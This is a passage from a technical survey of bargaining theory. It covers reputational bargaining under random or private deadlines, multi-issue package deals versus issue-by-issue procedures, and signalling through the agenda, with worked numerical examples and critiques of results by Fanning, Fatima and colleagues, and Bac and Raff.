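In that model, if party 1 demands a and party 2 demands b, party 1 gives in at the rate r₂(1 − a)/(a + b − 1). A random deadline gives party 2 a second reason not to wait. Let h be the rate at which the deadline arrives if it has not arrived already, so that the chance of its arriving in the next short interval is h times the length of that interval. On top of the cost of discounting, waiting now costs party 2 h(1 − a) per unit of time through the risk of losing the deal. To keep party 2 indifferent, party 1 must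 therefore give in at the faster rate

(r₂ + h)(1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

The corresponding rate for party 2 is (r₁ + h)(1 − b)/(a + b − 1). Near the last possible date, h grows without limit, and so do both rates. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of this literature, explain that some parties agree at the start, few agree in the middle when waiting does little harm, many agree near the deadline, and some miss it.

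Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between day 95 and day 100. Each party demands 0.6, has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and discounts at 5% per hundred days. About 17% of pairs agree in the first 95 days, 66% agree in the last five, and the other 17% never agree. If party 2's chance of being obstinate were only 0.5%, it would give in at the start half the time, because its reputation would otherwise grow too slowly.

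Agreements bunch only if the parties know roughly when the deadline will come. If it were equally likely to come at any moment in the hundred days, the risk would be substantial from the beginning, and about 97% of the agreements would come in the first 50 days. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) likewise describes Fanning's steadily rising rate of agreement as a result that holds for deadlines concentrated in a short interval.

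### Why fixed demands lead to the Nash solution

Fanning also finds that as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, the division of the pie approaches the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient either party is. This holds if every obstinate type has a fixed demand and there are enough different demands to imitate.

When obstinacy is very rare, almost all parties have to give in before holding out becomes convincing evidence of obstinacy. The standoff therefore continues until very close to the last possible date for the deadline. Discounting has only a limited effect over that time, while the risk of the deadline arriving keeps growing, so the comparison between the two parties eventually depends only on that risk.

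The probability that party 1 is still holding out then falls in proportion to the probability that the deadline has not arrived, raised to the power (1 − a)/(a + b − 1). For party 2, the exponent is (1 − b)/(a + b − 1). The party with the smaller demand has the higher exponent, so it builds its reputation faster, and its opponent has to give in at the start with a probability that approaches one. A party that asks for half the pie therefore wins against any opponent that asks for more.

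When the parties do not value their shares linearly, the same comparison shows that party 1 wins if

u₁(a)u₂(1 − a) > u₁(1 − b)u₂(b).

The left side is the product of the parties' gains under party 1's proposed division, and the right side is the product under party 2's. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product, so no rival proposal can beat it.

This limit may apply only when obstinacy is extremely rare. Suppose party 1's discount factor is 0.5 per unit of time, party 2's is 0.9, and the deadline falls in a very narrow window around time 1. Party 1 asks for half the pie and party 2 asks for 0.6 of it. Party 1's impatience puts it behind early in the standoff. Party 1 wins only if each party's chance of being obstinate is below about eight in a million. If the deadline is twice as far away, that chance has to be below about six in a hundred billion.

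### Demands that can change

The outcome is different if some obstinate types change their demands over time according to a schedule, instead of making one fixed demand. As obstinate types become rare, the division then approaches the one the parties would agree to in an alternating-offers game with the same deadline and no obstinate types, so it again depends on the parties' impatience.

The best demand is now the alternating-offers share for each moment, which changes as the deadline approaches. Let x be party 1's share. With linear values, x changes at a rate that makes both parties lose equally from a moment's delay. Suppose party 2 keeps offering x while party 1 insists on more, and let g be the amount by which party 1's demand exceeds x. Party 1's rate of giving in is then lower than party 2's by r₂ + h minus the proportional growth rate of g. Since g can never exceed the whole pie,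 its growth can't offset r₂ + h for long. Party 1's reputation falls behind party 2's, so party 1 has to give in at the start.

For a patient party 1 with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient party 2 with one of 0.5, the two assumptions lead to these shares for party 1:

| When the deadline may fall, with every moment equally likely | Obstinate types have fixed demands | Obstinate types can change their demands |
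|---|---|---|
| First unit of time | 0.5 | 0.565 |
| First 10 units | 0.5 | 0.778 |
| First 100 units | 0.5 | 0.859 |
| No deadline | 0.868 | 0.868 |

With fixed demands, party 1's share falls from 0.868 to 0.5 once the deadline has a latest possible date, however distant. This happens because the chance of obstinacy goes to zero while the date stays fixed, so the standoff always lasts long enough for the deadline to outweigh impatience. The other column is more plausible for distant deadlines, since a deadline 100 units away should barely affect talks in which one party loses half its payoff in each unit.

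Fanning and Wolitzky also describe a 2018 model in which the bargainers know when an event will happen but not how it will affect them. An election, for example, may change how much a political party loses by blocking a law. Both sides make aggressive demands and wait for the result, even when obstinacy is extremely rare. A compromise would benefit both, but offering one makes it safer for the other side to wait.

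A party may also be able to trigger the deadline. In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, a party can issue an ultimatum, which the other must either accept or take to an outside authority such as a court. Parties with justified claims get chances to do this at random times, and parties with unjustified claims can bluff. Suppose only party 1 can issue ultimatums and the range of possible demands is wide. If the chances arrive at a rate higher than party 1's discount rate, then as justified claims become rare, party 1's share approaches what it would get if its discount rate equaled that arrival rate. For example, if both parties have a discount factor of 0.9 and the chances arrive at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, party 1's share falls from 0.5 to 0.174. Party 1 does worse when its claim is unjustified because staying silent suggests that the claim is weak.

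### A known deadline with uncertain timing

Uncertainty about timing can have similar effects even when everyone knows the deadline. Fanning (2016), in the *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"*, considers deals that take an unknown amount of time to carry out. The example is transfer deadline day in professional sport, when two clubs may agree on a player's move before midnight but fail to finish the paperwork in time.

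If the paperwork is equally likely to take any time up to two hours, a deal agreed at 11 p.m. fails half the time, and one agreed at 11:30 fails three quarters of the time. Waiting therefore raises the chance of losing the deal, just as it does with a random deadline. If neither party discounts, the two models are formally identical. With discounting, the formulas differ slightly, but Fanning shows that agreements still bunch late and both results about the division hold. In practice, unlike with a random deadline, the clubs can lose a deal after agreeing to it.

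In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, the delay before an offer arrives is equally likely to take any value up to some maximum. The model has no obstinate types and essentially one symmetric equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state of the talks. The parties hold back at first and refuse some later offers, but on average they divide the pie almost evenly.

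Suppose an offer takes up to an hour to arrive, and acceptance is instant. If an offer arrives with six minutes left, a counteroffer has only a one in ten chance of arriving in time, so the recipient should accept any share above 0.1. If the same offer arrives with 30 minutes left, a counteroffer is much more likely to arrive in time, so the recipient may refuse. A party might therefore wait before sending an offer to put more pressure on the recipient, but waiting makes the offer more likely to miss the deadline. The sender can't control how much time will be left when the offer arrives, so some offers arrive early enough for the recipient to turn them down.

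### When only the proposer knows that time is up

In all the models so far in this section, both parties know equally little about the timing. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026), a revision of *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, only the proposer, who makes every offer, knows which round it is. The responder can't tell one round from another and doesn't remember earlier offers.

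Wittbrodt shows that a forgetful responder behaves just like one that chooses a single acceptance rule in advance and applies it in every round, so the forgetfulness need not be literal. For example, a committee might know the date but have a mandate that specifies which offers to accept, regardless of how many rounds remain.

In the main example, the proposer can make either a greedy offer, which leaves the responder a quarter of the pie, or a fair one, which leaves it half. A responder who knew the round would accept a greedy offer in the last one, so the proposer would make greedy offers throughout and the responder would accept the first. When the responder can't tell the rounds apart and both parties are patient enough, there are three kinds of equilibrium:

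- **Greedy.** The proposer always makes the greedy offer, and the responder accepts it immediately.
- **Fair.** The proposer always makes the fair offer. If it made a greedy one, the responder would assume that this was the first round and would usually or always refuse, expecting a fair offer next.
- **Mixed.** The proposer makes greedy offers until the last round, when it sometimes makes a fair one. The responder accepts a greedy offer two thirds of the time.

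The acceptance rate of two thirds makes the proposer indifferent in the last round between a two-thirds chance of keeping 0.75 and keeping 0.5 for certain. The first offer therefore fails with probability one third, whatever the discount factor and the number of rounds.

With two rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer makes the greedy offer in the last round about 53% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. The average payoffs are:

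| Equilibrium | Proposer | Responder | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.65 | 0.263 | 5.9% |

Not knowing the round can therefore double the responder's payoff, but only in the fair equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the proposer loses 0.1 and the responder gains just 0.013, because most of the proposer's loss goes to delay and failed deals. With three rounds and no discounting, the responder gains only 0.003 in the mixed equilibrium. The chance of no deal rises with patience, because the proposer must make fair offers more rarely to keep a patient responder willing to accept greedy ones.

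The proposer's limited choice of offers matters a great deal. Suppose instead that it can offer any share, there are two rounds, and its last offer doesn't depend on its first. If the responder expected to get x in the last round, it would accept any offer of at least d times x, since waiting is never worth more than that. With any discounting, the proposer would then offer less than x in the last round. This rules out every positive x, so the responder expects nothing and the proposer takes the whole pie immediately.

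Delay can return if the parties have to divide the money into whole cents, because the proposer may not be able to undercut by a small enough amount. But the effect is small. If the proposer would raise the offer from one cent of a dollar to two, the responder refuses the one-cent offer only about 1% of the time.

Many negotiators remember every offer but don't know when the other side will have to stop. Wittbrodt suspected in an earlier version of the paper that this case also has equilibria with delay, but did not solve it. The responder could learn about the deadline from each offer, so the proposer would have a reason to hide how little time was left, and there might be many equilibria.

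## Independent issues with uncertain deadlines

An employer and a new recruit may have to agree on salary, holidays and a start date. With several issues, each party can give way on the ones it cares less about, so both can do better than if they split every issue the same way. How much they gain depends on whether they negotiate the issues together or separately.

The usual model treats the issues as m pies of size 1. Each party puts a weight on every pie, and its payoff is the weighted sum of its shares, so the issues are independent. A party with weights 1 and 2 that gets half of the first pie and all of the second has a payoff of 2.5. Each pie shrinks by a discount factor every round. The factor can differ between pies, but the examples here use the same factor for all.

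*On Efficient Procedures for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) compares three procedures for parties with deadlines:

- **Package deal.** Every offer divides all the pies, and the other party accepts or rejects it as a whole.
- **Simultaneous procedure.** The parties sort the issues into groups and negotiate all the groups at the same time but separately. Each group has its own package deal, so a party can accept the offer on one group and refuse the offer on another.
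- **Issue-by-issue procedure.** The parties negotiate the groups one after another. They receive their shares of a group as soon as they settle it, and start on the next group a round later.

### Building a package

If both parties know all the weights, discount factors and deadlines, the talks end at the earlier of the two deadlines, and backward induction works much as it does with one pie. But before the last round, many packages would give the responder the same utility as refusing, so the proposer looks for the one that keeps the most utility for itself.

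To find that package, the proposer divides its own weight on each issue by the responder's. This ratio is the payoff the proposer loses for each unit the responder gains. The proposer starts with all the pies and gives them away in order, from the lowest ratio to the highest. It stops as soon as the responder has enough, so it splits at most one pie. The same method solves the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the most valuable load and can take part of an item.

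Fatima and colleagues give an example with three issues, two rounds and a discount factor of 0.5:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1's weight | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Party 2's weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Party 1's loss per unit that party 2 gains | 1 | 4 | 12 |

If party 2 refuses the opening offer, it takes all three issues in round two, when they have lost half their value. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875 to party 2. Party 1 can match this by conceding seven eighths of issue 1. It keeps the rest of issue 1 and all of the other two, for a payoff of 0.125 + 2 + 3 = 5.125.

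Now suppose the parties negotiate issues 1 and 2 as one group and issue 3 separately. In the group, refusing is worth 0.75 to party 2, so party 1 concedes three quarters of issue 1. On issue 3, party 1 has to concede half the pie, so it loses 1.5 while party 2 gains only 0.125. In the package deal, party 1 could give party 2 that 0.125 from issue 1 and lose only 0.125 itself.

| Procedure | Party 1's payoff | Party 2's payoff |
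|---|---|---|
| Package deal | 5.125 | 0.875 |
| Issues 1 and 2 together, issue 3 separately | 3.75 | 0.875 |
| Every issue separately | 3 | 0.875 |

With only two rounds, party 2 gains nothing from the package deal, because under any of these arrangements it can refuse and get half the original value of everything. With three rounds, party 2 makes an offer in round two and can use the trade-offs too. The package deal then gives the parties 5.25 and 0.75, while the two groups give them 4.69 and 0.63.

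The package deal is efficient when everything is known. The parties agree in round one, and no other division would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. The example with two groups shows that the simultaneous procedure can be inefficient. Finding the opening package takes O(mn) time for m issues and n rounds.

The package is also unique if no two issues have the same ratio. Suppose party 1's weights are 1 and 2 and party 2's are 2 and 4. The ratio is 0.5 for both issues, so party 1 can concede either one first without affecting its payoff. With two rounds and a discount factor of 0.5, it can give up three quarters of issue 2, or all of issue 1 and a quarter of issue 2. Party 1 gets 1.5 and party 2 gets 3 in both cases.

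### Who gains from bundling

According to Fatima and colleagues, both parties do at least as well with the package deal as with any division of the issues into groups, because a package allows every trade-off that the groups allow, and more. This reasoning holds for a single offer, but bundling also changes what the other party can get by refusing, which can hurt the proposer.

Suppose there are three rounds, the discount factor is 0.5, and the weights are as follows:

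| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1's weight | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Party 2's weight | 1 | 1 | 12 |

With a package deal, the calculation is:

1. In round three, party 1 would take everything. The pies would have a quarter of their original value, so this is worth 3 to it.
2. In round two, party 2 has to leave party 1 with 3. It can do so by conceding issues 1 and 2, and it keeps all of issue 3, which is then worth 6 to it.
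3. In round one, party 1 has to give party 2 a payoff of 6. It concedes half of issue 3 and keeps 9 for itself.

If the parties instead negotiate issues 1 and 2 together and issue 3 separately, party 1 gets 5.3 from the group and 4.5 from issue 3, for a total of 9.8 compared with 9 from the package deal. Party 2's payoff falls from 6 to 3.7. Party 1 prefers this grouping because it prevents party 2 from trading issues 1 and 2 for issue 3 in round two. The claim that the package deal is best for both parties is therefore false for some groupings, even without uncertainty.

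The claim does hold if the alternative is to negotiate every issue separately. A proposer can always keep the part of each pie that a round of delay would destroy, and divide the rest as the parties would in the next round. The responder accepts because it gets as much as it would by refusing. The proposer gets as much as it would by waiting, plus everything the delay would have destroyed. This is exactly what the proposer gets when the issues are negotiated separately, and it may get more with a package. By backward induction from the last round, neither party can lose from bundling.

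Fatima and colleagues also rank the simultaneous procedure as better for both parties than the issue-by-issue procedure, because when issues are settled one at a time, the later pies shrink before bargaining over them begins. But starting later also leaves fewer rounds before the deadline. This can change who makes the last offer on a pie, so one party may prefer to settle it later.

Earlier work compared procedures in games with known discount factors and no deadline. Fershtman (1990), in *The Importance of the Agenda in Bargaining*, showed that the order of the issues can affect the outcome when the parties negotiate them one after another. Inderst, in *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda*, found that the timing of the issues matters even when the parties are almost perfectly patient. When the parties choose how to negotiate unrelated issues, Inderst expects them to use packages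 in most cases, but the model can have several equilibria, some with long delays.

*Agenda Restrictions in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (In and Serrano, 2004) studies a rule under which each proposal can cover only one issue, though the proposer chooses which. When delay reduces payoffs only slightly, the game has many equilibrium agreements, and the parties reach some of them late. They can't disagree forever, because no equilibrium gives them payoffs close to zero. If proposals can cover any set of the remaining issues, the equilibrium is unique under certain conditions.

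The result for single-issue proposals depends on how quickly the parties can move from one issue to the next. Flamini's *A Note on Agenda Restrictions in Multi-issue Bargaining* adds an interval between settling one issue and starting another, and the multiple equilibria that In and Serrano found disappear. A known deadline has a similar effect on package deals, because the last round has only one possible outcome and backward induction then gives each party a single payoff in every earlier round.

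### Aiming an offer at a deadline

Fatima and colleagues then make both deadlines private. Each party knows its own deadline and the probability of each possible deadline for the other. Both parties know all the weights and discount factors. A party that reaches its deadline without an agreement quits, and both get nothing. (In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima and colleagues assume a known common deadline and make the parties' utilities uncertain instead.)

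A proposer no longer knows what refusing is worth to the other party, because that depends on the other party's deadline. Fatima and colleagues' method is to consider one package for each possible deadline, again working from the last round to the first:

1. In the last possible round, the proposer asks for everything. Its expected payoff is the remaining value of the pies multiplied by the probability that the other party has the latest deadline.
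2. In an earlier round, the proposer takes each type of responder in turn and works out what that type would expect from refusing. It then builds the cheapest package that this type would accept. If the type's deadline is the current round, refusing is worth nothing to it, so the package gives it nothing.
3. The proposer works out which other types would also accept each package. It gets the package's payoff from those that accept, and its expected payoff from continuing with those that refuse.
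4. It weights these payoffs by the probabilities of the types and chooses the package with the highest average.

With r possible deadlines, the proposer needs to compare at most r packages. It must again choose between screening and pooling offers, but each offer can now include trade-offs.

Fatima and colleagues illustrate the method with two issues and a discount factor of 0.5. Party 1 weights the issues 1 and 2, and party 2 weights them 2 and 1. Each party's deadline is either round one or round two. The probability that it is round one is 0.1 for party 1 and 0.9 for party 2. Party 1 makes the opening offer, and its deadline is in fact round one, so it has only one chance to reach an agreement.

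If party 1 demands everything, an early party 2 accepts, because it has nothing to gain by refusing. A late party 2 refuses. Party 1 therefore gets 3 with probability 0.9, or 2.7 on average.

To get a late party 2 to accept as well, party 1 must offer what that type expects from refusing. In round two, a late party 2 would take both pies, worth 1.5 to it after discounting, but only if party 1 was still there. The probability of that is 0.9, so refusing is worth 1.35. Party 1 can match this by conceding 0.675 of issue 1, which leaves it with 0.325 + 2 = 2.325.

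Since 2.7 is more than 2.325, party 1 demands everything. If party 2 is late, it refuses, party 1 leaves, and both get nothing. For an early party 1, the talks fail with probability 0.1.

Let p be the probability that party 2 is early. Party 1 gets an average of 3p by demanding everything and 2.325 by conceding, so it does better to concede when p is below 0.775. When p is just above 0.775, an early party 1 demands everything, and the talks fail about 22.5% of the time. When p is just below 0.775, party 1 concedes and the talks always succeed.

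In this example, bundling makes failure less likely. If the parties negotiated each pie separately, party 1 would have to concede 0.45 of each to satisfy a late party 2. That would leave it 0.55 of each, so it would demand everything whenever p was above 0.55. With p = 0.7, separate talks give party 1 an average of 2.1 and fail 30% of the time if party 1 is early. The package deal gives it 2.325 and never fails. An early party 2 also gains from the package, getting 1.35 instead of nothing, while a late party 2 expects 1.35 either way.

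### What a refusal rules out

If party 2 refuses, party 1 updates its belief. Under Fatima and colleagues' rule, party 1 rules out any type of party 2 whose deadline has passed, as well as the type it aimed the offer at. Party 2 likewise keeps only the types of party 1 that would have made the offer it received.

After a refusal, Fatima and colleagues' rule excludes only the type the offer was aimed at, although every type that expects less from waiting would also have accepted. Suppose three equally likely types of party 2 would need at least 0, 0.3 and 0.6 to accept, and party 1 makes an offer worth 0.3. The first two types would accept, so a refusal should convince party 1 that it faces the third. Under the rule, if no deadline has passed, party 1 would exclude only the second type and give the first a probability of one half. It might then demand everything in the hope of facing the first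 type, even though that type would have accepted the earlier offer. The methods of An and colleagues avoid this mistake by basing the new belief on all the types that would have accepted.

The rule can even exclude every type. Suppose party 1 is late in the two-issue example and concedes 0.675 of issue 1, and party 2 unexpectedly refuses. The rule excludes a late party 2, because party 1 aimed the offer at that type. But an early party 2 would have left after round one, so when round two begins, party 1 has no possible type left for party 2.

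Fatima and colleagues use the rule to limit how long the talks can last. Party 1 proposes in every other round, and each refusal is supposed to rule out one type. With r possible deadlines, only one type remains by round 2r − 1, so the parties agree by then unless a deadline ends the talks first. They can agree as early as round one under the package deal and the simultaneous procedure. Under the issue-by-issue procedure, they can't settle the third group, for example, before round three.

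The upper limit is doubtful when the deadlines are far away. If the possible deadlines are rounds 10, 20 and 30, the formula implies an agreement by round 5. But a party whose deadline is round 10 can bluff by refusing early offers, so a refusal doesn't necessarily rule out that deadline.

The running time for the package deal is O(mr³T(N − T/2)), where N is the latest possible deadline and T is the smaller of 2r − 1 and the actual number of rounds. Building one package takes time proportional to m. The factor r³ comes from considering every type of proposer, every type the offer could target and every type that might respond. The parties repeat the calculation for each round and start again after each refusal.

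With 10 issues, five possible deadlines and a latest deadline of round 20, the formula gives about 174,000 steps if the talks can last at least nine rounds. With 10 possible deadlines instead of five, it gives about two million steps if the talks can last at least 19 rounds. A computer can do this many steps quickly, but the more general method of Ceppi and colleagues is too slow for games of this size.

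Fatima and colleagues' method is fast partly because it works backwards using the initial probabilities, so it doesn't have to account for every sequence of offers and refusals that could lead to a different belief.

### Efficiency and uniqueness

Fatima and colleagues state that the package deal remains Pareto optimal when deadlines are private, meaning that no other outcome would make one party better off without hurting the other. In their own example, however, an early party 1 and a late party 2 both get nothing, although any package that gave each a share in round one would have left both better off.

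Before the parties know their deadlines, the chance of this failure is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. There is a further 9% chance that both deadlines are late. In that case party 1 still demands everything, because party 2 makes the last offer in round two and party 1 expects to get nothing then. Party 2 refuses and takes both pies a round later, when they are worth half as much.

Given what party 1 knows, demanding everything is its best choice. An offer that satisfied a late party 2 would also give 1.35 to an early party 2 that would have accepted nothing. The original efficiency result therefore holds only in a narrower form. If the parties agree on a package, they can't both gain by dividing the same pies differently, but they may agree too late or not at all.

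The claim about uniqueness also changes. Fatima and colleagues extend the condition from the game with known deadlines, so the outcome should be unique if no two issues have the same ratio. In the two-issue example, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. If p is 0.7, party 1 does better by conceding, and under their method it gives party 2 a payoff of 1.35.

In another equilibrium, party 1 concedes three quarters of issue 1 whether it is early or late, which gives party 2 a payoff of 1.5. Suppose party 2 would take any less generous offer as proof that party 1 is late and so will certainly be there in round two. A late party 2 would then refuse anything worth less than 1.5. Party 1 keeps 2.25 with the generous offer, but would get at most 2.1 on average from an offer that only an early party 2 would accept. The same reasoning supports every concession worth between 1.35 and 1.5 to party 2.

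These equilibria depend on what party 2 infers from an unexpected offer, and the ratios can't determine that inference. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains that much of the literature avoids this problem by letting only the uninformed party make offers.

### When types want to make different offers

In the two-round example, the initial probabilities remain correct because party 1 makes the same offer whatever its deadline. The method can fail when a party with a late deadline would rather make a different offer.

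Take the same two issues and weights, but with a discount factor of 0.9 and three rounds. Party 1 proposes in rounds one and three. Its deadline is round two (early) with probability 0.6 and round three (late) otherwise. Both parties know that party 2 can stay for all three rounds. Fatima and colleagues' method gives the following strategies:

1. In round three, a late party 1 takes everything.
2. In round two, party 2 can demand everything, which only an early party 1 would accept. At that round's values, this is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average. Satisfying a late party 1 as well would leave party 2 with only 0.6, so it demands everything.
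3. In round one, party 1 must therefore offer party 2 a payoff of 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. It concedes 0.81 of issue 1 and keeps 2.19, whether it is early or late.

But a late party 1 can get more by waiting. If it makes an offer that party 2 will refuse and then holds out until round three, it gets both pies, worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. It can do this whatever party 2 believes, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

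The argument that Di Giunta and Gatti made for one private deadline rules out every pure-strategy equilibrium here when the probability that party 1 has an early deadline is between 0.422 and 1. With a single pie and the same deadlines, that range started at 0.211. Trade-offs between issues let a party 1 with a late deadline satisfy party 2 in round one while giving up less, which narrows the range but doesn't eliminate it.

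Bluffing restores an equilibrium, as it does with a single pie. A late party 1 opens by offering nothing, and an early party 1 now does the same one time in six. After an offer of nothing, party 2 responds about 25% of the time with an offer that a late party 1 would accept, and otherwise demands everything.

Di Giunta and Gatti assume that only one deadline is private, whereas Fatima and colleagues assume that both are, but the conflict remains. Fatima and colleagues state their theorem for any probabilities, including when party 2's deadline is almost certainly late. The very small chance that party 2 has to leave early would then change the payoffs in the example only slightly, and a party 1 with a late deadline would still do better by waiting.

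The other relevant assumptions are the same: the parties take turns, know each other's discount factors, and leave once their own deadlines have passed. An and colleagues give a party a slightly negative payoff from an agreement after its deadline, so that it strictly prefers to leave. Fatima and colleagues set that payoff to zero and assume the party quits, which leads to the same behaviour.

The gap is in the proof that the strategies form a sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson's consistency test assigns small probabilities to unexpected actions, but Fatima and colleagues assign them to alternative beliefs. They then state that the strategies are best given the beliefs, without checking whether a party could gain by making an unexpected offer or by copying another type. An and colleagues call this optimisation "myopic" because it leaves out how a party could exploit the belief its own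 deviation would create.

The method can still suggest strategies, if someone then checks whether any type would gain by waiting or by copying another. An and colleagues cite a result that a computer can check in polynomial time whether given strategies form a sequential equilibrium, which is much easier than finding one. The strategies in the two-round example would pass this check, given suitable beliefs about unexpected offers, but those in the three-round example would fail at a late party 1's opening offer.

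When both deadlines are private, the parties may again have to randomise. If they can divide each pie only into a fixed number of parts, the game is finite and always has a sequential equilibrium, though not necessarily in pure strategies. Gatti's fast algorithm does not cover two private deadlines. A general method would have to track what each party learns about the other, while each has a reason to hide its deadline.

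## Settling independent issues one at a time

Negotiators often settle one issue and leave the others for later, even though a package would let each side give way on what it cares about least. Bac and Raff (1996), in *Issue-by-Issue Negotiations*, explained this by private information about patience. A party that offers to settle only one issue has to wait for the rest, and a patient party loses less from that wait than an impatient one.

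Their model adds a second pie to Rubinstein's game with an unknown discount factor, where party 2 is either strong (patient) or weak (impatient). *Multi-Issue Negotiation Under Time Constraints* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2002) describes a setting in which both parties know the size of both pies, each discounts the two pies at the same rate, and neither has a deadline. An offer can cover one pie or both, and the parties receive their shares of a pie as soon as they settle it. In equilibrium, the strong type may offer to settle only one pie.

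### What a single-pie offer proves

Suppose each pie has size 1, party 2 makes the first offer, and the parties take turns after that, whether or not they have settled a pie. Party 1's discount factor is 0.5. Party 2's is 0.9 if it is the strong type and 0.5 if it is the weak type. If party 1 knew party 2's type, the strong type would keep 0.909 of each pie and the weak type 0.667.

The strong type can't get its terms just by asking for them in a package, because the weak type values an immediate share equally and would ask for the same package. But the strong type can ask for 0.909 of the first pie and leave the second for later. Party 1 concludes that it faces the strong type and accepts. In round two, party 1 offers party 2 a share of 0.818 of the second pie, the least that a strong party would take. After the delay, that share is worth 0.736 to the strong type but only 0.409 to the weak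 type.

| Party 2's opening | Strong type's payoff | Weak type's payoff if it copies |
|---|---|---|
| A package on the strong type's terms, if party 1 accepted it | 1.818 | 1.818 |
| The first pie alone, on the strong type's terms | 1.645 | 1.318 |
| A package that party 1 is sure to refuse | 1.473 | 0.818 |

The last row assumes that party 1 takes the impossible demand as proof of strength and makes a suitable offer in round two. The weak type gets 1.333 if it reveals its weakness and settles both pies at once, so it has no reason to copy the single-pie offer, although the margin is small.

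Only the strong type loses by having to prove its type. It gets 0.173 less than it would if party 1 already knew its type. Party 1 gets 0.182 from a strong opponent whether or not it knows the type, and the weak type gets what a known weak type would get.

Whether the strong type makes a single-pie offer depends on p, the probability that party 2 is weak. If p is below 0.273, the cut-off from the single-pie game, both types can open with a package on the strong type's terms, and party 1 accepts. When p is higher, party 1 wants more from any package that both types might offer, because it could refuse, get 1.333 from a weak opponent in round two, and wait for a strong opponent's single-pie offer in round three. The present value of that plan to party 1 is 0.667p + 0.045(1 − p).

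With p = 0.8, a package would have to leave party 1 with 0.542, so the strong type would keep 1.458. It does better with the single-pie offer, which gives it 1.645. The two options are about equally good when p is one half, so the strong type separates the issues only if party 1 thinks its opponent is probably weak.

### Cheaper ways to prove the same thing

*A comment on issue-by-issue negotiations* (1997), by Lutz-Alexander Busch and Ignatius Horstmann, disputes how much of this is due to the agenda. Under Bac and Raff's assumptions about the discount factors, the strong type could signal its strength even if every offer had to cover both pies. It prefers a single-pie offer only because it loses less by it than by any other signal. In the example, a package that party 1 is sure to refuse also separates the types, but it delays both pies instead of one. If the parties received nothing until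 they had settled everything, the single-pie offer would lose this advantage. Busch and Horstmann also argue that both of Bac and Raff's theorems are wrong as stated, though the main one, on signalling by issue-by-issue talks, can be corrected.

A single-pie offer is the strong type's best signal only because delays come in whole rounds. If the strong type in the example could choose how long to wait, as in the model of Admati and Perry (1987), it would need to stay silent for just under half a round to deter the weak type. It could then offer a package on its own terms and get 1.734, more than the 1.645 from the single-pie offer. *A note on efficient signaling of bargaining power* (Bac, 2000) shows more generally that when both kinds of signal are available and the issues are perfect substitutes, the strong type does best to wait and then make an offer on everything.

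The issues may differ in ways that make a partial offer worthwhile again. In *Signaling bargaining power* (Bac, 2000), a buyer can ask for only part of a good. If the good is consumed over time, and a strong buyer would consume it more slowly than a weak one anyway, the strong buyer signals strength by asking for a portion. The strong buyer may lose nothing by doing this, having not wanted the rest yet. If the good is durable and the discount factor is high, the strong buyer's signal involves delay.

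### When only a single-issue offer works

An unreasonable package does not work as a signal if the weak type would also gain by proposing it. Suppose party 1's discount factor in the two-pie example is 0.9 instead of 0.5. Because party 1 is more patient, it can take much more from a weak opponent, who now gets 0.364 from the two pies together. The weak type would get 0.474 by making an impossible demand and then accepting the terms for a strong party a round later, so it would copy the strong type.

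The strong type can still separate itself with a single-pie offer, but it has to give up most of that pie. Suppose it offers party 1 0.873 of the first pie. A weak type that copied this offer would get 0.127 now and a share worth 0.237 from the second pie, which is no better than revealing its weakness. The strong type gets 0.127 plus 0.426, or 0.553. When p is 0.9, a package that party 1 would accept from both types leaves party 2 only about 0.42.

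Busch and Horstmann built models in which issue-by-issue talks have this special role. In *Signaling via an agenda in multi-issue bargaining with incomplete information*, Busch and Horstmann (1999) found that when the informed party can choose the agenda, the types pool less often and a signalling equilibrium appears. The private information is the discount factor, as in Bac and Raff's model, but neither party receives anything until they settle both issues.

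*The Game of Negotiations* (Busch and Horstmann, 1999) allows either rule for carrying out agreements and makes a buyer's valuation the private information. The buyer opens the talks with a seller whose costs are zero. Both sides know that good X is worth 1 to the buyer, but only the buyer knows whether good Y is worth a high or a low amount. The discount factor is common and known, but a buyer who values a good more still loses more by waiting for it.

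Say the discount factor is 0.9 and Y is worth 1.4 or 0.8. If the parties exchange each good as soon as they agree on it, the low-value buyer can signal as follows:

1. It offers 0.618 for X alone. With no private information, it would pay only 0.474.
2. The seller concludes that Y is worth 0.8 to the buyer, and accepts.
3. In round two, the seller asks 0.421 for Y, and the buyer pays.

The low-value buyer gains 0.723. If the seller were almost sure that Y was worth 1.4, a package the seller would accept immediately would leave this buyer with only 0.663. A high-value buyer gains 1.263 whether it copies the low-value buyer's offer or reveals its valuation. If it copies the offer, it pays too much for X and gets the low price for Y a round late, and the delay reduces its gain more than the low-value buyer's. An impossible demand for both goods wouldn't deter the high-value buyer from copying,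 because it would gain 1.307 by doing so.

The order matters because if the parties settled Y first, both types of buyer would want the same low price immediately, and nothing the seller learned would affect the price of X. Busch and Horstmann therefore conclude that the "easy" issue, the one whose value both sides know, comes first. Negotiation manuals also advise starting with easy issues, but their reason is to build trust and momentum. In the model, the reason is that one type of buyer can make a concession that the other type wouldn't match.

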